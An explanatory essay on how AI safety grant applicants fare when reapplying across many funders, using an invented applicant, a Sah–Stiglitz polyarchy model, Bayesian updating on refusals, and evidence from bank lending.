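# Reapplying across many small funders and the survival of weak AI safety projects

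## Who funds AI safety projects, and where can a refused applicant go next?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it depends on grants from foundations, pooled funds, government programmes and individual donors, each of which decides separately what to support. An applicant refused by one funder can therefore reapply, which here means sending the same proposal, or a lightly revised one, to another funder or to several at once. Each additional funder makes it more likely that a good project rejected by mistake will find support, but also that a poor one will. It also makes it harder for any one funder to end work it thinks is failing.

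Dorota, an invented applicant, is an independent researcher who wants $60,000 to spend six months testing whether deception by a language model leaves traces in the model's internal activity. Her request is ordinary. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the first place researchers like her usually applied, once published a lightly fictionalised list of applications it had narrowly accepted or narrowly refused. The first entry was a six-month, $60,000 stipend for independent research that included detecting deception. In early November 2026, the LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, tells Dorota that it will not support her.

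According to EA Funds, which housed it, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35m. It slowed to 20 grants in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF*, their farewell post, gives two main reasons: they had other work that they thought more valuable, and many of the grants they liked best (to individuals, to for-profit companies, to projects close to policy) carried legal risk for the charity behind the fund. They also retired the name, because they thought the LTFF's record reflected particular people's judgement and a new team should earn its own. Of the roughly $3.7m that remained, about $2.8m was for existing applicants and about $0.9m went to start the replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time grantmaker and had published no grants by 1 November.

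### The routes open to her

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best guide to where Dorota can apply next. Manifund, a platform that hosts public grant proposals, updates it regularly. As of 1 November, the bulletin lists six funders that take general applications, including the one that has just refused her.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Grant size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
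| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $64m | About $550,000 on average in the 2026 main round | Usually weeks for a fast grant, six to eight months for a full round |
| Lightcone Commons | $45m | Unpublished | Two months planned for the first round |
| BlueDot Impact | $11m | Up to $20,000, or $20,000 to $200,000, depending on the programme | From 5 days to about 4 weeks |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10m | Unpublished | First reply within 21 days, as a target |
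| Manifund | $8m | Up to $500,000, about $42,000 per project on average | Days, at its fastest |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4m | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present |

The simplest option is to apply to another fund. GTR, a grant programme that a Berlin foundation opened in September 2026, requires a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. BlueDot, a training organisation that began giving grants at scale this year, has several programmes. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000, which would cover about two months of Dorota's work, but the form takes about 15 minutes and the average decision takes five days. Its Career Transition Grants could cover the whole six months if the project is her way into full-time safety work. According to BlueDot's *Grants* page, applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, though BlueDot says that people from its courses and community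 are more likely to get a Rapid Grant.

She could also look for a regrantor, someone a donor or platform has given a budget to spend on their own judgement. Manifund hosts several, including Marcus Abramovitch, who leads the Falcon Fund. It mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. SFF, which the investor Jaan Tallinn set up and mostly paid for until this year, has around 40 "Speculators" in a similar role, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to commit. To apply there as an individual, Dorota would need a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that agrees to receive and administer the grant, because SFF cannot recommend money for an individual without one (SFF, 2026).

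To reach Manifund's regrantors, an applicant has to post her proposal publicly, where any other donor can also find it. This can help her reach funders that have no application form, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund built for speed. That fund made 28 grants worth $2.77m through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026.

Lightcone Commons, which launched in July, uses one application form for several funders. A panel of evaluators assesses the projects and recommends grants, and the funders may follow its recommendations. Lightcone Commons imports proposals from Manifund, so Dorota may need to write little new material. The second round closes in mid-December, but its cutoff is three weeks earlier, so she has a couple of weeks to apply.

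Private donors are the hardest funders to observe from outside. Some find projects through public listings, but many more find them through introductions. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest funder. In an open call on AI governance that closed in January 2026, it told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists wanted to hear about promising grants, and asked permission to pass applications on to them.

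Dorota already has a finished proposal, so she could probably put it in front of four more decision-makers in a day or two. Funders also encourage refused applicants to try again. SFF recruits new recommenders for each yearly round and tells refused applicants that next time "you'll likely be seen by different people." Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance said that projects under $200,000 a year should ideally find their money elsewhere, but were welcome "if your proposal has been rejected by other funders."

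### Where most of the money is

So there are a lot of doors. There is much less behind them than their number suggests.

Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85bn across thirteen funders. The six that take general applications account for $142m (7.7%), and Coefficient Giving accounts for $1bn (54%). The remaining six account for about $710m and are mostly closed to applicants they don't already know. The OpenAI Foundation ($250m) has no application route for AI safety work. Longview Philanthropy ($200m) finds most of its grants through its own research, and Astralis ($100m) takes no unsolicited requests. Macroscopic ($100m) accepts emails but does not answer most of them.

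These numbers are rough. They count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot gives to someone else. Several entries are guesses. Manifund, for example, got GTR's $10m by spreading a €50m pledge over three to seven years. Coefficient's $1bn is its allocation to catastrophic risks, which may include work outside AI. But the openly available share is small even allowing for large errors. Halving Coefficient's figure would raise it only to about a tenth.

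Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, but it also has open calls. One of these, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is open to individuals as well as organisations, and Coefficient promises most decisions within three months. The call covers training, events, groups and media, but it is not primarily for direct technical research, so it is of little use to Dorota.

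"Many small funders" is a fair description of the market for small projects, but not of the field's money as a whole. Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants in 2025 worth $324m, an average of about $1.7m. An organisation that needs $5m a year and loses Coefficient's support cannot replace it with grants from BlueDot, and the Transformative AI Fund's expected budget for 2026 is less than $5m. A single funder's refusal can still be close to final for an organisation of that size, while for Dorota it is an inconvenience.

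The funders are also less separate than they look. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's money, provided $29m of the $63m in SFF's 2026 main round and is helping to fund Lightcone Commons. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6m over three years. Shared money matters less when different people make the decisions, as they often do. But Lowe Lundin, who heads the fund that refused Dorota, is also one of the fifteen evaluators Manifund lists for Lightcone Commons, so Dorota's second application could reach the same person as her first.

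### How often applicants succeed

Recent acceptance rates at open rounds are low. grantmaking.ai, a new project hosted by Manifund, gave away $1m in July 2026 and funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4%, in a programme that funds AI work alongside causes such as asteroid hunting and famine relief. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a government-led fund launched in July 2025, was larger and more formal. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes more than 800 applications, a shortlist of 101 and 60 awards, so at most 7.5% of applicants got money. About 59% of those shortlisted were funded. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small programme for work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applications in its first round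 this year.

The LTFF used to fund a much larger share of applications. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair of the fund, records 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020 (16%) and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023 (30%). The applicant pools differ too much for these rates to show that funders have become five times pickier. A round that anyone can enter with a short form will draw more hopeless applications than one that asks for a full research plan, so its acceptance rate will be lower even if the standard is the same. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers screened out 143 applications, and the acceptance rate among the rest was 7.5%.

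Reviewers in that round endorsed 91 applications, but the money covered only 33 projects. So dozens of applicants were refused even though at least one reviewer thought their work worth funding.

### What a refusal contains

Refused applicants usually get almost no feedback. SFF gives none to applicants who receive no recommendation, and Coefficient Giving told governance applicants not to expect any in most cases. Hamp, in *Hamp's Shortform*, describes a generic rejection email from EA Funds for a small community-building grant. The email included a link asking for feedback on the fund but gave Hamp none, which Hamp wrote "sure would help me improve!" Kristoffersson, in *David Kristoffersson's Quick takes*, accepts that AI safety funders cannot write to everyone individually and asks them to share statistics with applicants instead.

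Funders most readily cite a lack of time when explaining why they don't give refused applicants feedback. Coefficient expected many submissions and wanted to spend its limited capacity on the most promising ones. With 581 applications and 33 grants, even ten minutes of feedback for each refusal would take more than 90 hours.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, which an LTFF fund manager wrote before the closure, adds several other reasons. An assessment may rest on private information. Public criticism of a small applicant looks like bullying and invites a fight. Other funders may copy a published verdict even though it was highly subjective. Some promising applicants would stay away if they knew that a fund might publicize its doubts about them. Most of these are arguments against making doubts public, and they are weaker against telling Dorota privately.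 The shortage of time still applies in her case, and sometimes so does a fund's duty of confidentiality to a referee.

According to the same post, the main reason for refusing an application is that the expected results don't justify the expense, so even a sound project can be refused. Perhaps the most common of the post's anonymised cases is an applicant whose earlier grant produced work so mediocre that the fund preferred to spend its money elsewhere. Another applicant had presented a research idea as new, but an outside scientist told the fund it was routine in that subfield.

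Funders also refuse projects that do not fit their approach. Astral Codex Ten told its 612 unsuccessful applicants that it had turned down some good ideas for this reason. It had refused others because of conflicts of interest or a shortage of money, or because its evaluators could not examine the proposal closely enough to feel comfortable with it. This last problem is widespread. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the whole field lacks the grantmaking capacity to spend its coming money well, especially on smaller opportunities.

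Funders refuse some applications because of concerns about the applicant. The LTFF manager's list includes credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts. It also includes a case in which the manager hesitated over a few "yellow flags". A different funder paid without making the same checks, as far as the manager could tell, and none of the worries came true.

Some refusals have little to do with the applicant. *Closing the LTFF* says that legal and operational constraints came to shape which grants its author would consider. In SFF's 2026 round, the company that runs the process declined to facilitate some applications that SFF's evaluators had recommended. Applicants get the same short email whatever the reason, and it is hard to know how much weight the next funder should give a refusal.

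### Weak, harmful and failing

People often call a refused project "bad", which blurs three different problems.

A weak project is one whose expected benefit is below what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Suppose a competent pair of engineers asks for $60,000 to build a test of whether chatbots flatter their users, and several decent tests of this already exist. Theirs would be slightly better and would do no harm, but the money could fund six months of work on a question that nobody has studied. Because weakness depends on the alternatives, the same proposal can be weak in a year when funding is scarce and worth funding when there is more money available. A grant that achieves nothing may still have been a good decision, since the definition concerns expected benefit. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and a few to do enough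 good to justify the rest.

A harmful project is one expected to do more harm than good, so it would be better unfunded even if the money were free. For example, a group might plan to publish working code that strips the safeguards from openly downloadable AI models, hoping to shame developers into building sturdier ones. Developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so if the code mostly helps people who want a model without safeguards, the project does more harm than good.

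A failing agenda is a line of research that has had time and money but whose results no longer justify continuing it. For example, a team might have spent six years and $4m on a method for proving that neural networks will behave safely. The method works on tiny networks, but every attempt to scale it up has failed, and the team promises the same result in each new proposal. The early grants may have been excellent bets, since the first funders could not have known how the work would turn out. The case for stopping rests on the six years of results that the next funder can examine.

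It isn't clear from Dorota's email which of these groups her project belongs to, and it may belong to none. The LTFF never revealed which borderline cases it had funded, and a reader complained about this. A project like hers, so close to the funding line, could be slightly weaker or slightly better than the alternatives, and two careful evaluators could easily disagree about which.

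## How do more funders change a weak project's chances?

Suppose every funder Dorota tries has the same chance, p, of saying yes, and that each decides without regard to the others. One funder refuses her with probability 1 − p. Two in a row refuse with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all of n funders refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. She needs only one yes, so her chance of finding the money somewhere is

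1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an applicant's project is good and each funder has a 50% chance of seeing that, applying to four more funders gives her a 94% chance of being funded by at least one. If the project is weak and each funder has a 5% chance of liking it anyway, her chance is 19%. A single funder is ten times as likely to back the good project as the weak one, but with four funders the good project is only about five times as likely to be funded.

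### From one funder to ten

Suppose 200 of 1,000 projects are good and 800 are weak. Each funder approves a good project with probability 0.5 and a weak one with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented but not far-fetched. A single funder would approve 14% of applicants, which is between the LTFF's old 30% and the roughly 6% of recent open rounds.

| Funders | Good projects funded (of 200) | Weak projects funded (of 800) | Weak share of funded projects |
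|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| 2 | 150 | 78 | 34% |
| 3 | 175 | 114 | 39% |
| 5 | 194 | 181 | 48% |
| 10 | 200 | 321 | 62% |

The single funder rejects half of the good projects, which is a serious failure. With ten funders, almost every good project gets funded, but so do 40% of the weak ones, and most of the funded projects are weak. This happens even though each funder still rejects 95% of the weak projects it reads.

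Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few additional funders. The second funder adds 50 good projects and 38 weak ones, and the third adds 25 good and 36 weak. By the tenth, almost every good project already has funding, so that funder adds about 0.2 good projects and 25 weak ones.

### One approval or all of them

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general version of this problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986). They compared two ways of arranging people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, such as a bureaucracy, a project has to pass every level. In a polyarchy, any one person can approve it. Sah and Stiglitz had competing firms in mind as the polyarchy, but independent funders fit just as well.

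With two evaluators, a polyarchy accepts a project with probability p(2 − p), which is the formula above with n = 2, and a hierarchy accepts it with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more projects of every kind and tends to err by funding weak ones, while the hierarchy tends to err by rejecting good ones. In the worked example, two funders in a polyarchy back 150 good projects and 78 weak ones, while two in a hierarchy back 50 good and 2 weak. A hierarchy of ten levels would fund almost no projects.

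The two systems differ only on projects where the two evaluators disagree. In the example there are 176 of these, 100 good and 76 weak. The polyarchy funds all of them, and the hierarchy funds none. Funding them is the better policy as long as a weak project wastes less than about 1.3 times what a good one gains, with both measured against the best other use of the money.

The same reasoning gives a best number of funders. If a good project gains as much as a weak one wastes, two is best, because a third funder brings in more weak projects than good ones. If a good project gains ten times what a weak one wastes, six is best. A tenth funder is worth having only if the ratio is at least about 130. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, proved more generally that the best number of evaluators in a polyarchy rises when the pool of projects improves and falls when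 evaluation gets more expensive.

So a lot depends on how big the successes are. Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, argue that venture capitalists, who face common but limited losses and rare but very profitable successes, need a different structure from organizations that face rare but very large losses, such as the US drug regulator with its multi-stage review. AI safety funders tend to see themselves as closer to the venture capitalists, at least when a failed project wastes money but does no harm.

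According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), grants from four people, totalling $143,000 in August 2023, got the research group Timaeus started. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient Giving. According to *Our grantmaking process*, by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of the LTFF, the fund's team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of such public communication. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the grants, who naturally chose successes. They show that a small early grant can matter a great deal, but they don't establish whether the average ratio is closer to 1, 10 or 130.

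A committee, as Sah and Stiglitz define it, is a middle course in which every member evaluates every project and a project needs some minimum number of approvals. If the ten funders in the example required two yeses instead of one, they would fund 198 good projects and 69 weak ones. With three yeses, they would fund 189 good projects and 9 weak ones. Requiring more approvals screens out weak projects because a second independent mistake about the same project is rare. However, all ten funders would have to evaluate every project and pool their votes, which separate funders don't normally do.

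### When funders judge alike

Everything so far assumes that the funders' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all ten funders make the same decision on half of all projects, perhaps because they ask the same referee or share a view about which research matters, and decide independently on the other half. A good project's chance of funding is then the average of 50% and 99.9%, or 75%, and a weak project's is the average of 5% and 40%, or 23%.

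Shared judgment among the ten funders cuts the number of weak projects funded from 321 to 181. But it also leaves 50 good projects unfunded, when ten independent funders would have missed almost none. Two fully independent funders would do better, backing the same 150 good projects and only 78 weak ones. If Dorota's proposal is one of the 50 unfunded good projects, neither her second application nor her ninth has any real chance.

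There don't seem to be any published figures on how much AI safety funders agree with each other, so the best evidence comes from ordinary science funding. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than differences between reviewers or other noise, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. To get an average score that met the usual standard for good reliability (0.75), the funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

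Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers, such as some being harsher than others, explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Expert reviewers disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. If AI safety funders are similar, a second application is a fresh draw, and applying again matters more than finding a generous funder.

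Some evidence suggests that reviewers agree more often. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement between reviewers of the EU's Marie Curie research grants, even before they discussed their scores. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several earlier studies that found low agreement had covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, and that agreement looks higher over the full range. AI safety funders also have more in common than a random pair of Norwegian reviewers, since they share donors and in at least one case an evaluator. The assumption that they act as a single decision-maker half the time is a guess, and the true share could be higher or lower.

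### Raising the bar

The ten funders in the example all keep the standard that would suit a funder working alone. They don't have to.

Suppose each funder gives every project a score. Weak projects' scores follow a bell curve, and good projects' scores follow the same curve shifted upwards. If 5% of weak projects pass a funder's bar, the bar is 1.645 standard deviations above the weak projects' average. Half of the good projects also pass, so the bar is at their average, and the two averages are 1.645 standard deviations apart. If the bar rises to 2.576 standard deviations above the weak projects' average, only 0.5% of weak projects pass. The bar is then 0.93 standard deviations above the good projects' average, and about 18% of good projects pass.

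For a lone funder this would be a terrible policy, because it would back only 35 of the 200 good projects. With ten independent funders it works very well:

- A good project's chance is 1 − 0.824¹⁰, or about 86%.
- A weak project's chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

That comes to 171 good projects and 39 weak ones funded, compared with 100 and 40 for the single funder with the ordinary bar. So the damage in the earlier table comes from many funders each keeping a bar that suits a single funder, not from having many funders.

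This does not depend on unusually perceptive funders. The funders in the example would score about 0.30 on the Norwegian measure of reliability, close to the best of the four funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied. If reliability were 0.18, as it was for the worst of the four, a single funder that funded 5% of weak projects would fund only 32% of good ones. Ten funders with the higher bar would together fund 57% of good projects and still only about 5% of weak ones.

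Funders may raise their bars without being told to, as Sah and Stiglitz thought firms would, up to a point. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck its approvals and that the projects it sees include other firms' rejects, so it demands more than a bureau in a hierarchy would. With fixed bars, a worse pool of projects favors the hierarchy. But when the bars adjust, the polyarchy does better in their worked case whenever fewer than half of the projects are good.

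However, their equations also imply that each firm sets its bar too low for the good of the whole system. A firm that looks only at its own results treats a good project it turns down as lost, although another firm may well take it on, so it rejects too few projects. A foundation that judges itself by the success of its own grants would make the same mistake. If it cares about what the whole field achieves, it has a reason to be stricter.

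The low acceptance rates in recent rounds don't prove that funders have already become stricter. If applicants in the example go from funder to funder until one says yes, the ten funders read about 6,800 proposals in total, many of them already rejected by other funders. They approve 7.6%, roughly the rate in recent open rounds, even though none has changed its bar. With the higher bar, they would approve 2.4%. Real pools differ from the invented one, so the example doesn't show that the bars are too low either.

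Raising the bar is also risky when funders judge projects alike. If the ten funders in the example raise their bars and then all make the same decision on every project, they fund 35 good projects and reject the other 165. If they all make the same decision half the time, they fund 22 weak projects and 103 good ones, hardly more good ones than a single funder with the ordinary bar would fund. The policy also does little if only one of the ten adopts it, since the number of weak projects funded then drops only from 321 to 298.

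### What the formula leaves out

**Budgets.** With the ordinary bar, ten funders make 521 grants, compared with 140 from one funder. At Dorota's $60,000 each, that is $31m instead of $8m, and the formula sets no limit on the budget. If there is only enough money for 140 grants, the ten funders have to set a much higher bar. With the same bell curves, they would fund about 127 good projects and 13 weak ones, compared with the lone funder's 100 and 40. Sah and Stiglitz likewise found that a polyarchy limited to a fixed number of projects has to set a higher bar than a hierarchy.

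A shortage of money can therefore partly raise the standard for funding without any deliberate effort by funders. The grantmaking.ai round, for example, ran out of money long before it ran out of endorsed projects. But the shortage may be easing. Manifund estimates that SFF alone will give almost twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. If funding grows faster than the supply of good projects, funders will have to keep their standards high deliberately.

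The formula assumes that everyone applies everywhere, which is plausible in AI safety because an application often takes less than an hour. Even BlueDot's longer forms take about 45 minutes, and Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals that closed in October, estimated under an hour for the first stage. A 5% chance of $60,000 is worth $3,000 on average, and even a 0.5% chance is worth $300, which is decent pay for an hour's work. So the effort of applying won't discourage many weak projects, even if funders raise their standards.

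Most of the burden falls on the funders. One funder reads 1,000 proposals. Ten funders with the ordinary bar together read about 6,800, and 94% of those are for weak projects, because good ones find money quickly and leave the pool. With the higher bar, the ten read about 8,800. The field is already short of evaluation time, so funders might read each proposal less carefully, which would move the bell curves for good and weak projects closer together.

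Some applicants give up long before the tenth refusal, and the share of funded projects that are weak depends heavily on which ones do. If good applicants quit after two refusals while weak ones try all ten funders, funders using the ordinary bar support 150 good projects and 321 weak ones, so 68% of the funded projects are weak. If weak applicants quit after two refusals and good ones persist, they support 200 good projects and 78 weak ones, so 28% are weak.

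It is hard to say which is more realistic. Good researchers may have more confidence in their work, but they also have better job offers. Delay probably makes things worse, since someone living on savings can't wait for many slow decisions in a row. Applying to several funders at once helps, but each then has to read a proposal that another may be about to fund.

Higher bars make persistence more important. With the ordinary bar, a good project makes about two applications on average before it finds a funder. With the higher bar it makes about five, and an applicant who gives up after three refusals has only a 44% chance of being funded. A funder that becomes stricter because it expects others to fund the good projects it rejects is relying on people like Dorota to keep applying.

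The formula also assumes that applicants don't revise their proposals between attempts. Suppose a weak applicant learns just enough about presentation from each refusal to raise the next funder's chance of saying yes by one percentage point, from 5% on the first attempt to 14% on the tenth. The chance of eventual funding is then 63% instead of 40%. Good projects gain almost nothing from the same polish when ten funders apply the ordinary bar, since nearly all get funded anyway.

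But a revision can also improve the project itself. If Dorota learns that someone has already run her main experiment and designs a better one, her weak project may have become a good one, and getting funded on the fifth attempt wouldn't mean the earlier refusals were mistakes. Funders rarely explain their refusals, so most applicants have to guess what to change, and rewriting an abstract is much easier than rethinking an experiment.

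## How much does another funder's refusal reveal?

The next funder to open Dorota's proposal may know only that the Transformative AI Fund turned it down. The refusal is some evidence against it. In the invented pool of 1,000 projects, the first funder supports 100 good projects and 40 weak ones, which then stop looking for money. The 860 still looking include 100 good ones, so the good share drops from 20% to 12%. Economists call this adverse selection. The projects still seeking money are worse on average than the original pool because better ones have already found it.

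### What the LTFF turned down

The LTFF fund manager who compiled the anonymised refusals shown earlier meant the list to warn new grantmakers, and rich donors who were starting to pick projects themselves, about adverse selection. Many of the projects on the list later got money from another funder or a private donor.

Some of the refusals were based on facts that a donor who read only the proposals would have missed. One applicant sounded smart and had a promising plan, but an earlier LTFF grant to the same person had produced no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation. In another case, a different funder told the manager about serious problems with the project lead's professional competence, in a field where that mattered a lot.

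Other refusals were closer to judgement calls. One application had plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements, but the manager and several colleagues could not work out how the research differed from ordinary work on making AI models more capable. Another applicant wanted to re-evaluate AI safety from an academic perspective that the field had neglected. The manager asked an acquaintance in roughly the right discipline, who thought the applicant's publications lacked rigour but did not know the subfield. A second funder could easily have asked someone else and heard something different.

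The list can't show how often the LTFF was right. The manager picked cases partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm, and altered details to protect people. The list also includes the applicant with "yellow flags" whom another funder backed without trouble. The manager offers this case as an example of how damaging too much caution can be.

Several donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would, and they could do it faster. When that manager checked, the LTFF had already refused some of the projects and would probably have refused others. A reader of the list described funders who draw the opposite conclusion from a missing LTFF grant. They reason that if a project is the LTFF's sort of thing and the LTFF hasn't funded it, there is probably something wrong with it.

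According to the fund manager, other funders may never have seen the project, or they may have refused it for bad reasons, for reasons that don't matter to the new funder, or for good reasons. How the new funder heard of the project helps a little in telling which. A project that is well known in the community has probably already applied to the usual funders, but one that reached the new funder through a private introduction may not have applied anywhere.

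### Updating on a refusal

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 20% of projects are good, the odds that a given project is good are 1 to 4, or 0.25. After a refusal, the new odds are

old odds × (chance that a good project gets refused ÷ chance that a weak one does)

The funder in the worked example refuses 50% of good projects and 95% of weak ones, so each refusal multiplies the odds that a project is good by 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. One refusal lowers those odds from 0.25 to 0.13, a probability of 12%, which matches the head count above.

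The table extends this to three independent refusals. It also gives the chance that the project is good if the next funder reads and approves it. That funder is always the ordinary one, which approves half of good projects and 5% of weak ones.

| Earlier refusals | Good, if earlier funders approve 50% of good projects | Same, once the next funder approves | Good, if earlier funders approve 20% of good projects | Same, once the next funder approves |
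|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 71% | 20% | 71% |
| 1 | 12% | 57% | 17% | 68% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 41% | 15% | 64% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 27% | 13% | 60% |

Three refusals are nearly conclusive evidence that a project is weak if the funders usually recognise good ones. If the funders turn away 80% of good projects, the same three refusals leave the chance that the project is good at 13%, not far below the starting estimate.

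A refusal from a very selective funder reveals almost nothing about a project's quality, even though an approval can reveal a lot. Suppose a funder approves 5% of good projects and 0.5% of weak ones. It is ten times as likely to back a good project as a weak one, like the ordinary funder, so its approval is equally strong evidence. But ten refusals in a row from such funders would lower the chance that a project is good from 20% to only about 14%.

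When a funder is short of money, its refusals reveal little, however good its judgement. Suppose a funder never makes a mistake but can afford only 6% of 1,000 applicants, about the rate in recent open rounds. It funds 60 of the 200 good projects. The other 140 are among the 940 it refuses, so about 15% of the refused projects are good. With these numbers, a single refusal from such a round can't lower the estimated chance that a project is good below about 15%. The LTFF in its generous years approved 30% of applications and could in principle have funded every good one, so its refusals could have been much stronger evidence against a project.

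The Long-Term Future Fund made clear that money decided some cases. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, its list of borderline applications, which included one much like Dorota's, it told donors that extra money would go to projects of similar or slightly lower quality. In the grantmaking.ai round, 58 applications got a reviewer's endorsement but no grant. Those refusals probably came with some evidence that the projects were good. If an endorsement were as informative as an approval in the table, it would raise the chance that a project is good from 20% to 71%. The true figure is lower, because an endorsement from one of several reviewers is weaker evidence and the funders presumably chose their favourites first.

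The same arithmetic applies to the other possibilities on the LTFF manager's list. If a funder turns away half of its applications for reasons unrelated to quality, such as legal risk, one refusal lowers the chance to 16% instead of 12%, and three refusals from such funders lower it to 10%. The chance is also 16% if the new funder knows only that nobody has funded the project, and thinks it equally likely that one earlier funder or none saw it.

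Several refusals may also be weaker evidence than they seem if the funders' decisions aren't independent. If three funders all follow the same referee's advice, the next funder learns only one opinion, and the chance that the project is good is still 12%, as it was after one refusal. If the three make a shared decision on half of all projects and decide separately on the rest, the chance after three refusals is 8%, compared with 3.5% if they always decide independently.

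All of these figures depend on the starting 20%, which is invented, but a funder can still use the size of the adjustment. After three refusals from ordinary funders, it needs evidence about seven times as strong to be as confident as it would have been about a fresh application. Approval from a second independent reviewer would more than meet that requirement, raising the chance that the project is good from 27% to 78%. Even at 27%, the grant is worth making if a good project gains at least 2.7 times what a weak one wastes. Refusals are therefore a reason to review an application more closely, though they sometimes justify dropping it.

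A funder may need to adjust its estimate of a project even before anyone has refused it. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a post of advice to a new grantmaker, points out that a grant makes the difference only if nobody else would have paid. Suppose Dorota applies to four funders at once. If any of the other three would have said yes, the fourth's money wasn't needed, so the fourth should ask how good her project is likely to be if all the others refuse. This is the winner's curse seen in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. The argument is correct but incomplete, because it gives no value to a grant that another funder would have made. If the fourth funder pays for something the third would have supported, the third keeps its $60,000 for another project, which preserves most of the value when the two want similar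 things.

### Borrowers who try another bank

Banks have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI safety funders have, and they have the advantage of knowing which loans went bad. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models a market in which each bank runs its own imperfect test on loan applicants. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average successful borrower becomes less creditworthy. The table of ten funders shows the same mechanism.

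Broecker also showed that when all banks charge the same interest rate, each has a reason to undercut the others, because the bank with the lower rate gets a better set of borrowers. Grants don't have interest rates, but a funder that answers in five days might get a similar advantage over one that takes six months, since it would see more projects before anyone had refused them.

Shaffer was the first to look for the effect in real loan losses, in *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (1997), a working paper that appeared in final form the next year. In Shaffer's model, good and bad borrowers go from bank to bank until one accepts them or all have refused. The model predicts that new banks will do especially badly, because when they open, their applicants include a backlog of people whom every older bank has turned away.

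The data covered all US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995, about 475,000 quarterly observations. In their first year, new banks wrote off loans at a rate 60% below average, probably because loans take a while to go bad. In years three to six, their loss rate was roughly double that of mature banks. It was still 37% to 56% higher in years seven to nine, and the difference became too small to distinguish from chance in the tenth year.

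Shaffer then compared nearly 3,000 mature banks in more than 300 metropolitan areas in 1990. Banks with more local rivals had higher losses. A sixth bank in an area was associated with a loss rate 0.027 percentage points higher, just under 3% of the average, and each further bank with a smaller increase. The relationship held for commercial loans but not for consumer loans. One possible reason is that consumer lenders all consult the same credit bureaus, so an applicant rejected by one is less likely to be accepted by another.

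These results fit adverse selection but don't prove it. New banks might lose money because they are inexperienced, although Shaffer notes that regulators make them hire experienced people for the key jobs. Banks in crowded markets might lose more because they lend more aggressively. In the 1990 comparison, the number of banks and the other local factors together explained less than 2% of the variation in losses.

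*The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market* (Carmichael, 2017) uses individual records, which are more convincing. Lending Club and Prosper were the two big American websites for personal loans, and both set their rates by algorithm. Carmichael looked for people whom Lending Club had rejected and Prosper had accepted on the same day. Neither company published names, so Carmichael matched records by date, city and length of time in a job, keeping only cities with very few applicants. This produced 192 matches. Repeating the procedure with dates about a month apart, when any match would be a coincidence, gave an average of four, so about 98% of the matches were probably real.

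Prosper borrowers whom Lending Club had rejected were twice as likely to default as other Prosper borrowers with the same interest rate, loan size and term. People whose loan listings Prosper had cancelled were 75% more likely to default on a loan from Lending Club. Neither lender had met the applicants or knew the local gossip, and both had much the same kind of data. But they processed it differently, and each company's refusal still contained information that the other had missed.

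Applying widely does not necessarily make an applicant suspect. *Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate applying widely from being turned down. It covers 1.3 million American mortgages and 3.3 million applications, and uses credit checks to count how many lenders each borrower had tried in the previous 45 days. Lenders could not see this count. Borrowers who had tried more lenders were less likely to repay and less likely to be approved, even when they looked the same on paper.

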